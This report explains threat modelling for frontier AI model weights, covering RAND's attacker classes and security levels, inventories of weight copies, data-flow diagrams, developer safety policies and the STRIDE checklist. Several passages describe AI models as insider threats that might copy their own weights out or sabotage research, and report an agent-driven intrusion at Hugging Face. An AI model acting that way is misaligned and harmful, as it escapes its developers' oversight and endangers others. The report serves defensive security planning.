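# Threat modelling and control scoring for frontier AI model weights

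## What model weights are and why they need a threat model

Threat modelling means writing down what an organisation wants to protect, who might attack it, how they could succeed and which defences could stop them. Control scoring builds on this by estimating how much each defence lowers the attacker's chance of success. Security engineers have long applied such methods to ordinary computer systems. This report covers their use for a newer asset, the weights of frontier AI models. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time.

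### Weights, checkpoints and inference

A large language model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers. These numbers are close to random when training begins. A program feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this over trillions of words. The final numbers are the model's weights. They hold the trained model's capabilities, and anyone who has them can run the model. Engineers distinguish weights from biases, another kind of learned number, but the research organisation RAND (2024) uses "weights" for both in its study of how to protect them.

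A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, made during or after training. Training runs last weeks or months on thousands of chips, some of which fail, so engineers save checkpoints regularly to avoid starting over. A developer therefore holds many copies of nearly the same asset, some of which predate the safety training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

Customers of a closed commercial model never receive its weights. They send text to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), and the servers run the model on that text, a process called inference, and return the answer. Because the developer controls the machines that handle every request, it can keep logs, block some requests and close the accounts of people who abuse the service.

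None of that applies to someone who holds a copy. The thief runs the model on machines the developer cannot see, and a short round of further training (fine-tuning) can remove the model's refusals. The thief also avoids most of the expense. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an inference cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (tokens are fragments of words, about four to every three words). These figures date from 2024 or earlier and prices have changed since, but what matters is the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. At half a cent per thousand tokens, a thief who spent $1 million on computing could generate about 200 billion tokens, or some 150 billion words.

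### What the weights do not supply

The thief still needs computing power to run the model. A frontier model takes up terabytes, too much for any single chip, so it has to run on many at once. A modest cluster is enough for a small team's private use, but serving millions of customers takes data centres.

The architecture specifies how the weights fit together, including the number, type and order of the network's layers. Without it, the weights file is hard to use. RAND thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. It also regards the architecture as harder to keep secret than the weights, because an engineer could memorize it and far more employees need to know it. The architecture's secrecy is therefore very weak protection for a threat model to rely on.

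A deployed model also relies on software that runs it efficiently, and on the tools, search functions and standing instructions that turn it into a product. A capable team can rebuild much of this, but it cannot easily work out the training method from the weights, so a thief gets the current model without the means to train the next one.

These gaps make theft harder but do not prevent it. RAND names computing power and architecture as the only two prerequisites for unrestricted misuse, and judges such misuse entirely feasible. It also gives a practical reason for guarding the weights first. Their size makes copying them easier to notice or block than copying a design document, and most legitimate uses do not require anyone to read the whole file. Training data, by contrast, often come from public sources or commercial sellers, so the developer does not have exclusive control over them.

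### Motives for theft

Profit is probably one of the weaker motives for stealing model weights. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he calls hastily written, Banerjee argues that a thief who sold public access to a stolen model would have to compete on price with its developer, with fewer chips and no economies of scale. He thinks another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but doubts there is much of a market, because a stolen model would quickly lose its premium if openly released models trail the frontier by only a couple of months.

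Criminals can more easily hijack an organisation's paid access to language models and resell it than steal the weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's security researchers call this "LLMjacking" and saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. The victim pays for the computing, whereas someone who steals weights has to pay to run the model.

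Misuse without guardrails is a more serious motive, because the thief needs neither customers nor scale. Banerjee's examples are mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development. He also sees value in stealing an unreleased model if it speeds up AI research. In his hypothetical, a developer's internal model makes its researchers five times as productive. A rival state that stole the model could make the same gain and might overtake the developer's country. If he is right, the most valuable target may be a checkpoint unknown outside the laboratory.

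How much a thief would learn about building models is less clear. Banerjee expects the thief to learn little beyond the architecture, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents. The thief might then be able to extract trade secrets by prompting the model. A reader who replied to the post doubted that prompting would work, but thought the weights might reveal some of the training data.

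Some attackers might want to publish the weights because they believe AI should be open. Banerjee considers this unlikely for a state, which would face diplomatic consequences once the theft became known. The developer could also prove the theft, for example by training the model in advance to respond to a secret phrase in a particular way. His list of attackers also includes a model that copies its own weights to machines where nobody supervises it.

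These motives call for different defences. An activist who wants to publish the weights only needs to get the file out once and does not mind being detected afterwards. A state that wants a secret research advantage has to stay hidden, because a developer that discovers the loss will tighten its security and may change its plans.

### The public record

The best-known case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared with selected research partners in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the full weights soon appeared online, allegedly through one of those partners. By July of that year Meta had made a pledge on the security of model weights, and Fortune judged that a similar leak would clearly have broken it. Meta had also openly released the successor, LLaMA 2, so the harm from the original leak is hard to isolate. In the second case, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed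 in January 2024 that one of its models had leaked. From these two cases, RAND counts at least one, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; a developer cannot recall copies that others have made.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that there were no publicly confirmed thefts of model weights as of December 2025. This is consistent with the two leaks only if a leak through a partner does not count as theft. The distinction matters little for a threat model, because the developer loses control of the model either way.

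Several incidents in 2026 came nearer to the subject without amounting to the loss of a frontier developer's weights:

- In April, Anthropic said that it was investigating unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account that a small online group got in through a system for outside vendors, partly with access that one member had as a contractor's employee. The group could use the model. No one reported that it had taken the weights.
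- In July an intruder reached some internal datasets and service credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for the public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models.
- In October attackers twice broke into Fireworks AI, which runs openly released models for business customers.

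The Fireworks case is the closest to a theft of weights. The company discovered the first intrusion on 6 October and at first found no sign of access to customers' models or datasets. On 23 October criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines, and a day later they used that access to reach the machines. 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險*, writes that Fireworks' November update lists customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights among the material the intruders accessed. The Russian business outlet Инк also names model weights, but Greig mentions only "datasets and other AI-related data". None of the three identifies the models, and access to part of a file does not amount to a usable copy. Given the company's business, the files may well have been customers' adaptations of open models, whose underlying weights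 anyone can download.

A short list of known thefts is weak evidence of safety, because it includes only thefts that victims noticed and disclosed. The attackers with the strongest reasons to steal also have strong reasons to keep quiet. Even after a victim detects an intrusion, it can take time for others to find out. According to Инк, Fireworks noticed the suspicious activity on 24 October, but its customer Notion learned only on 6 November that the attackers might have reached Notion's data.

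### Questions from Congress

American legislators have begun to ask developers for the missing information. In April 2026, Senator Banks's office (2026) published letters asking nine AI companies how they guard against Chinese espionage and insider threats and whether they can prevent the theft of their models. In the autumn, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, sent letters to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. According to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, he requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to weights, and details of the security measures in place. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group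 could endanger humanity. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Alper distinguishes theft of this kind, of which few cases are known, from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese firms of distillation many times. A distiller sends requests through the normal interface and uses the answers to build an imitation, while someone who steals the weights has the original model.

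Even with full answers, Khanna would still need to know how likely an attacker is to get past the companies' security measures. He would learn only something about the attackers from a count of known attempts, and what the companies have bought from a list of their security measures. Describing the likelihood of a successful attack requires a few more terms.

### Threat, vulnerability, control and risk

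If someone keeps a bicycle in a shared courtyard, the threat is a thief who wants bicycles and can get in. A vulnerability is a weakness the thief can exploit, such as a thin cable lock or a gate that does not latch. A control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits the attack, such as a steel lock, a repaired gate or a neighbour who watches the yard.

Risk combines the chance of a loss with its size. Suppose, for illustration, that the bicycle is worth £500 and the chance of theft is 10% a year. The expected loss is then £50 a year. If a steel lock defeats seven in ten of the thieves who would otherwise have succeeded, the chance falls to 3% and the expected loss to £15. That £15 is the residual risk, the risk left once the owner has counted the controls. In symbols, with *p* for the chance of success without the control, *L* for the loss and *e* for the share of successful attacks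 that the control would stop:

residual risk = *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L* = 0.10 × (1 − 0.7) × £500 = £15

The 0.7 is a control score, an estimate of how much a control lowers an attacker's chance of success, on a stated scale (here 0 to 1).

These quantities are harder to estimate for weights than for bicycles. A cyclist can see that a bicycle is gone, but a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Police record enough bicycle thefts to estimate *p*, but too few thefts of frontier weights are known to calculate a rate, so *p* has to be estimated by reasoning about how an attack would unfold. The loss *L* has no market price, and much of it would fall on people outside the company. RAND makes the related point that one security team's peculiar view of the danger can have consequences well beyond its own organisation. Outsiders therefore need a way to follow the team's reasoning, and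 a written threat model provides one.

### The order of work

The example lab is an invented company that trains a frontier model and sells access to it through an API. Any number attached to it is an illustration. Its security team could simply buy well-regarded products, but it would then have no means of telling whether three of them guard the same door while another stands open. It works in this order instead:

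1. **Draw the system.** The team maps where the weights and checkpoints sit, which people and programs can read them, and where data pass between parts that the lab trusts to different degrees. A forgotten checkpoint on a research machine belongs in the drawing as much as the copy that serves customers.
2. **Choose the attacker.** A lone amateur and a foreign intelligence service call for very different defences. RAND's five classes of attacking operation offer a common scale.
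3. **List the threats.** The team goes through the drawing part by part with a checklist, so that it does not stop at the attacks that come to mind first.
4. **Join the threats into paths.** A stolen password does not hand anyone the weights. The intruder still has to reach the place where the lab stores them, gain the right to read them and move terabytes out.
5. **Score the controls.** For each path, the team estimates how much each control lowers the attacker's chance, and looks for single events that would defeat several controls at once.
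6. **Choose controls.** Money and staff time go where they reduce the residual risk most, above a minimum that the lab keeps everywhere.
7. **Test the scores.** The team checks its estimates against exercises, incidents and outside review. A score of 0.9 for a control that a hired tester walks past in an afternoon is wrong, and the correction often means going back to the drawing.

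## Setting the scope: where the weights are and which attackers count

The example lab has trained one model with 1 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. It stores each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a full copy takes up 2 terabytes (TB). As before, the lab's numbers are all illustrative. The security team has to find out where the copies are before it can draw a diagram of the system.

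### Counting the copies

RAND considered five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model (fine-tuning, for example), internal deployment for the developer's own use, public deployment through an API, and on-premises deployment, in which another organisation runs the model independently. Different teams tend to run these environments and may not know about each other's copies. The example lab asks each team in turn and gets this list:

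| Environment | Where the weights sit | Copies | Who or what can read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training cluster | 1 | Training programs, 25 engineers |
| Training | Checkpoint store | 40 | Training programs, backup software, 25 engineers |
| Research | Part of the training cluster | 12 fine-tuned variants | 60 researchers and the AI coding agents that work for them |
| Internal deployment | Reserved part of the rented inference fleet | 4 | Serving software, possibly the cloud provider's administrators |
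| Public API | Rented inference fleet | 60 in chip memory, 3 on disk | Serving software, possibly the cloud provider's administrators |
| On-premises | Nowhere | 0 | Nobody |

That makes 120 copies of a model that most of the staff think of as one thing. The lab's rules forbid weights on research workstations, but a search of the drives finds another copy. A researcher had rounded the weights to 4 bits each to run the model on fewer chips, which shrank the file to 0.5 TB. This rounding makes a model somewhat less accurate but usually leaves most of its abilities intact, so the team counts the file. A file's size can also overstate how much a thief would have to copy. A checkpoint for restarting a training run can be several times larger than the weights because it also contains the training program's working figures, which a thief could leave behind.

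RAND treats additional, less secure copies of the weights as a separate attack vector, because an attacker who finds one can ignore the defences around the others. It recommends that developers gather all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with restricted access, and calls this a prerequisite for many other forms of security. RAND (2024) said when announcing its study that this and its other priority measures were not in wide use, although developers could adopt them all within a year. The example lab deletes the workstation copy and every checkpoint that nobody can give a reason to keep. This takes very little effort and leaves fewer places to defend.

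The team also records that its threat model leaves out techniques, design know-how and sabotage of the model. Techniques and know-how are valuable too, but *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so nobody can gather them in one place. The example lab's threat model covers only the theft and copying of weights, so it is not evidence about anything else.

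### Drawing the data flows

A data-flow diagram shows processes (running programs), data stores, outside parties and the data that move between them. Engineers usually draw the movements as arrows and mark trust boundaries with dashed lines wherever data or commands pass between parts that the organisation trusts to different degrees. The diagram omits most of the detail in a network plan, such as cable routes and machine types. It is meant to show where someone could cross from a less trusted part into a more trusted one.

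The example lab owns its training cluster and checkpoint store, which share a data centre. It rents the inference fleet from a cloud provider at three sites. Researchers sit at workstations in the office and send jobs to the cluster. A build pipeline turns source code, including packages from outside suppliers, into the programs that run on the cluster and the fleet, and a key-management service holds the keys that decrypt the stored weights. As a table, the diagram looks like this:

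| Flow | What moves | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster to checkpoint store, and back | Encrypted weights, 2 TB per copy | None |
| Checkpoint store to inference fleet | Encrypted weights, 2 TB per site | Lab / cloud provider |
| Key-management service to cluster and fleet | Decryption keys, under a kilobyte | Key service / everything else |
| Workstations to training cluster | Code and commands | Office / weight systems |
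| Training cluster to workstations | Results, logs, sample outputs | Weight systems / office |
| Staff and AI agents to internal deployment, and back | Prompts, answers, code | Office / weight systems |
| Customers to inference fleet, and back | Prompts, fine-tuning data, answers | Public internet / lab |
| Outside suppliers to build pipeline | Software packages | Supplier / lab |
| Build pipeline to cluster and fleet | Programs ready to run | Pipeline / weight systems |

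Only the first two flows need to carry close to 2 TB in one transfer. The team writes sizes on the arrows because a transfer that large anywhere else would be suspicious. The key flow is tiny, but an attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key to read them. The build pipeline never reads the weights, but it belongs in the drawing because its programs run on machines that hold the decrypted weights, so whoever controls the pipeline can control what those machines do.

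The lab's engineers use the rented machines every day as if they owned them, so they can easily forget the boundary between the lab and its cloud provider, which is the kind the Fireworks attackers crossed. On-premises deployment would add a boundary that is harder to secure, because a customer would hold a full copy of the weights on machines the lab does not operate. The lab would have to redraw the diagram before signing an on-premises contract.

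A lab can choose how tightly to draw the innermost boundary. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, includes only the systems that need direct access to the weights, and places them in what it calls weight enclaves. It lists training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings). Under the draft, AI models carry out experiments elsewhere, in confined environments. By the same test, the example lab finds that its interpretability team needs to read the weights but its workstations and build pipeline don't.

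A tight boundary can limit how a lab trains its models. The draft standard requires each enclave to sit in a single building, and any transfer above a fixed rate must use encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could rule out training one model across distant data centres and list the problem as an open question. A lab that trains this way would have to change its methods or accept a looser boundary.

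### RAND's five classes of attacking operation

With the drawing done, the team has to decide whom to imagine attacking it. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity (OC), and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted its 2024 definitions unchanged in 2026. Each is a comparison. An operation belongs to a class if it is roughly as capable as the people, time and money in this table would be, or less so:

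| Class | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access. Insiders have much less of everything except access |
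| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

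The titles are only intuitive examples, and RAND states that the definitions override them. The classes are thresholds along a continuum, and each includes the capacities of every class below it.

RAND classifies operations rather than attackers, so one attacker can appear in several classes. A skilled criminal group counts as OC2 when it sends the same attack to thousands of companies and as OC3 when it spends months on one company. The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of their projects reach OC5. To determine which class applies, a lab therefore has to judge how highly a foreign intelligence service would prioritise its model, as well as whether the service is interested in AI.

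The budgets can mislead outsiders who price an attack by what its tools would cost to develop from nothing. RAND warns that states reuse tools and infrastructure they have already paid for, so one more operation costs them far less. RAND also assumes that the attacking state is foreign and works in secret. Weights would be much harder to protect if the developer's own government used state power against companies on its soil.

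### Security levels as goals and as lists

RAND defines a security level (SL) for each class, with the same number. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateur attempts, an SL2 system most professional opportunistic efforts, an SL3 system crime syndicates or insiders, and an SL4 system most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

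RAND also gives each level a benchmark, a list of measures that it estimates to be the minimum for meeting the goal. The lists rest largely on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed over details of SL3. On the highest levels, opinions ranged from thinking the SL3 list would stop every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer that has implemented everything on the SL4 list has therefore met RAND's best guess at what SL4 requires, but could still fail to stop an OC4 attack.

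A developer that claims a level also needs to say which asset it covers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use separate scales for weights and know-how, and suggest that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for weights while staying at level 2 for know-how.

### Insiders and crime syndicates in one class

OC3 includes both crime syndicates and insiders such as a disgruntled engineer. A syndicate has money, tools and colleagues but starts outside every boundary in the diagram, while the engineer may have none of those things but already be logged in to the training cluster. RAND groups them because robust defence against each takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. Its SL3 list therefore includes all the measures needed against either.

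This makes sense for budgeting, but it can mislead a lab. A lab that has implemented most of the SL3 list might call itself close to SL3 even if every missing item concerns insiders. The numbering also makes insiders look like a problem to tackle after OC2, though any company with employees has potential insiders from the start. RAND notes that the SL2 threat model leaves insiders out, and that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

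Insiders also differ in how much support they have. RAND's list of attack vectors includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job, all of which a foreign intelligence service could use. An engineer working for such a service has an insider's access plus the patience and technical support of an OC4 operation, unlike a lone employee with few resources.

Developers do distinguish between types of insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protections it uses for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Describing the standard only as covering insider threats would obscure this change.

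An AI model can also act as an insider. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat. Such models might sabotage research or copy themselves out. The example lab's coding agents can already read the fine-tuned variants on the cluster. The lab's team splits OC3 into four entries: outside groups, employees acting alone, employees working for someone else, and AI agents with the lab's own credentials.

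### From what the model can do to a target level

RAND leaves the choice of security level to others. That choice depends on what a thief could do with the model and who would want to do it enough to pay for an attempted theft.

A lab has to set its security level by the strongest group with a reason to steal the model, including groups that would only pass it on. Suppose a model could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. Amateurs are the people most likely to need that help, but protecting the weights from amateurs isn't enough, because a more capable group could steal and publish them. Any amateur could then get them, as anyone could get LLaMA's weights once they leaked.

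A model that speeds up AI research would attract a different thief, such as Banerjee's rival state, which could justify a far larger operation than any criminal would pay for. Published advice on securing such a model differs by one level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers across the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", while Thiergart and colleagues name an AI lab approaching fully automated research as a primary use case for SL5.

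In RAND's terms, the disagreement is over whether a state would use a standard operation against such a lab or make it one of its few top priorities. Anthropic also writes that, outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, security should match the strongest plausible attackers. If these include the most capable states, a model that could automate AI research would surely be among their top targets. SL4 would then fall short of Anthropic's own test, even if cost and feasibility explain the choice.

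The example lab's evaluations show that its released model could give a novice significant help with known biological weapons, but could not replace the lab's researchers. The team expects the strongest likely thieves to be organised criminals, well-funded extremists and its own staff, so it chooses OC3 as the attacker level to defend against and sets SL3 as its target. It also tests each path against an OC4 operation, because its next model may be valuable enough to attract one.

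A checkpoint may cross a dangerous threshold weeks before anyone evaluates it, so if the team expects the finished model to need a given security target, it applies that target from the start of the training run. Some protections take years to build, so RAND advises developers that need to climb several levels quickly to start the slow measures for higher levels alongside the easier ones. Thiergart and colleagues' task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

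### What the developers have committed to

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all publish rules that link what a model can do to how they protect it. Anthropic describes its first policy, from September 2023, as a set of if-then commitments to introduce stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft, if a model exceeded certain capability levels. The documents have since diverged. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, dated 15 April 2025, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting it in August.

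Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Three of its thresholds bear directly on the theft of weights:

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
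| A substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | Roughly SL4 |
| Full automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research | Ambitious security research projects, central logs of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with maximal access, up to the chief executive |

Anthropic considers the last threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. It mentions SL4 only in the industry recommendations, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. That may justify the policy, but outsiders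 can no longer infer from a model's capabilities that Anthropic has SL4 security, so they have to look for direct evidence of it.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, has raised its standard for misuse risks to a new "Security Level 2+", according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework update. The new level adds measures to RAND's SL2 against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, the two groups that RAND combines in OC3. A reader cannot tell from the label how much of SL3 the company has adopted. The update also introduces Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches one of the framework's critical thresholds.

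OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, reports that a High rating triggers security controls in each of the three categories OpenAI tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For self-improvement, a model rates High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The Decoder summarises the rule differently, writing that OpenAI must secure High models before deployment and Critical ones during development. The difference matters because a thief can copy weights months before public release.

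The commentary also noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. That gap became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. It wrote that by then it had begun monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including during training and evaluation. A developer that waits until a model reaches a threshold before planning its response may have to plan while the model is already on its servers.

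### When AI raises the attackers' skill

RAND defined its attacker classes in 2024 by number of people, but an amateur can now use software to do much of the work. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people on the same capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

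In an earlier RAND study, participants attempting the challenges had up to eight hours and could use chatbots based on the leading models of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost no one solved the harder challenges, including people with some background in cybersecurity. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs by itself, using two Anthropic models that were publicly available by April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human supervisors did little except deal with stalled processes.

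That is 2% of an OC1 attacker's budget, spent on tasks that technically trained people had failed the year before. But nobody was watching for intruders in the exercises, and the study did not measure how much AI helps defenders. Sperisen and colleagues think that tests of this type are nearly too easy to be useful. They cite a report on Claude Mythos Preview by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, as a sign that larger simulated networks may soon become too easy as well if nobody defends them. Both results show that an attacker's expertise has become a poor guide to what the attacker can do against poorly maintained software, but neither shows that an amateur could steal from a frontier developer.

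RAND's scale can accommodate part of this change. It classifies an operation by comparing it with what a certain number of people could do, so an amateur whose agent works as well as a professional is running an OC2 operation. The change affects the lists of controls more. RAND based them on experts' estimates of what each class could do in 2024, and warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. The goal of SL2 is still to stop OC2 operations, but the measures on the 2024 list may no longer be enough. There may also be many more attempts, which would make it more likely that at least one gets past a defence that usually works.

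AI has done more to weaken the assumption that an attacker's skill, money and access rise together. An agent can find a software flaw, but it does not give an amateur a badge to the data centre, a friend on the research team or a government's legal cover. AI therefore moves an attacker up the scale for attacks on software but hardly at all for physical entry. The effect on approaches to staff is probably in between, since a model can write a convincing message but cannot easily offer someone a credible bribe.

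The July intrusion at Hugging Face is even harder to place on RAND's scale. Axios attributes it to an unreleased OpenAI model, so it had no team of human hackers to count and no attacker's budget in the ordinary sense. It can be ranked only by its results. A lab whose model could do this to another company also has to consider what the model could do from inside the lab's own network.

The example lab keeps the five classes so that it can compare its work with RAND's and other developers'. But for each attacker on its list, the team separately records software skill, starting access, money and influence over staff. An amateur with an AI agent is rated OC2 for attacks on software and OC1 for everything else. The team dates each entry and reviews all of them whenever a more capable model becomes available to the public.

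## Listing the threats with STRIDE

The example lab's team has its drawing of the system and its list of attackers, and now has to work out what could go wrong in each part. The team can check each part against STRIDE, a list of six types of threat.

### What the letters mean

*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) introduced the six types for Microsoft's product teams to use while designing software. The paper appeared in an internal journal, and Shostack writes in *20 Years of STRIDE* that outsiders could not read it for more than a decade. The checklist is still in use, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison teaches it in *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a course chapter revised in October 2025.

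Each letter stands for the violation of one property that a secure system should have:

| Letter | Threat | Property it violates |
|---|---|---|
| S | Spoofing: posing as another person or program | Authentication (the system knows who it is dealing with) |
| T | Tampering: changing data or programs without permission | Integrity |
| R | Repudiation: acting in a way that nobody can later prove | Non-repudiation (records show who did what) |
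| I | Information disclosure: data reach someone who should not see them | Confidentiality |
| D | Denial of service: making a system unavailable | Availability |
| E | Elevation of privilege: gaining rights that the system should have withheld | Authorisation |

Spoofing and elevation of privilege are easy to confuse. An intruder who logs in with a training engineer's password is spoofing, and can do whatever that engineer can do. If the intruder then uses a software flaw to change the checkpoint store's permissions, which the engineer is not allowed to do, that is elevation of privilege. The lab would need different defences for each.

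### Applying the letters to a drawing

Microsoft's early threat modelling relied on brainstorming. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack (2008) thinks this may work for experts, but that even their lists can have gaps and be hard to reproduce. Shostack, who was then in charge of the company's method, found that the instruction to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many engineers, and compares it to asking a security expert to think like a professional chef.

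Two of his colleagues analysed past vulnerabilities, and Microsoft used their work to develop a more structured procedure called STRIDE per element. It relies on the observation that certain threats tend to affect certain kinds of element in a data-flow diagram. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, give the usual mapping:

| Element | Letters to check |
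|---|---|
| External entity (an outside party) | S, R |
| Process | S, T, R, I, D, E |
| Data flow | T, I, D |
| Data store | T, I, D |

Shostack adds repudiation for stores that hold logs, because an attacker may delete the logs to hide what happened. An analyst works through the diagram like this:

1. Pick an element and look up its letters.
2. For each letter, ask how that threat could occur here, given the assumptions the team has written down. Microsoft's reference book has 12 threat trees, which break each general threat into more specific ones.
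3. Write down each credible threat, with enough detail for someone else to check it.
4. Decide what to do about it. Shostack's order of preference is to redesign the system, use a standard defence, devise a new one with caution, or accept the risk under the organisation's rules.
5. Move on to the next element.

The example lab's diagram has six processes: the training cluster, inference fleet, internal deployment, build pipeline, key-management service and workstations. It also has one data store, nine data flows and four external entities (staff, customers, suppliers and the cloud provider's administrators). The team therefore has 6 × 6 + 1 × 3 + 9 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 74 questions to answer, and each can have several answers. With 20 elements, the diagram is small by Microsoft's standards. Shostack writes that a typical one has between 10 and 150.

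The analyst can save time by treating similar elements as one, which Microsoft calls reduction. The lab's 60 copies in chip memory all run on the same kind of machine with the same software, so one analysis covers them. But reduction is risky when elements only look alike. If the cloud provider uses a contractor to maintain one of its three sites, that site needs its own analysis.

In the other variant, STRIDE per interaction, the analyst looks at a sender, a receiver and the data that pass between them. When an external entity sends input to a process, the variant's reference chart lists spoofing and repudiation as threats. For a customer's request to the inference fleet, the analyst would ask whether someone else could be using the customer's account, and whether either side could later deny the exchange. Looking at interactions makes it easier to see who trusts whom at a boundary, but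 the chart is larger. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) quotes Shostack's remark that the variant is "too complex to use without a reference chart handy".

Microsoft's *Security Briefs* suggests a looser routine in which the team brainstorms first and turns to STRIDE when it gets stuck. This suits a team with experienced members. The example lab's team is new to threat modelling, so it uses the per-element procedure.

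### The example lab's first list

The mapping gives only three letters for a data store, but the checkpoint store is more than a set of disks. A program answers requests to read and write the files, and it has accounts and permissions of its own. The team therefore checks all six letters for the store, as it does for the inference fleet and the build pipeline. It finds several threats in most cells. Here is one from each:

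| | Checkpoint store | Inference fleet | Build pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | An intruder logs in with a training engineer's stolen credentials | An unapproved machine poses as an inference server | An outsider publishes a package under a name that resembles a trusted supplier's |
| T | Someone edits the list of accounts that can read checkpoints | Someone alters the serving software so that it writes the weights to disk | Someone changes a program after its review |
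| R | An engineer copies a checkpoint through a shared account, so the log does not show who did it | A cloud administrator inspects a machine, and no record reaches the lab | A change goes in without a record of who approved it |
| I | Someone outside the training team reads an unencrypted checkpoint | A program belonging to another cloud customer reads weights left in chip memory | The pipeline's logs reveal a password for the training cluster |
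| D | An intruder deletes checkpoints, and staff restore them from a poorly protected backup | A flood of requests overloads the fleet, and staff add servers without the usual checks | The pipeline fails during an urgent repair, and engineers install software by hand |
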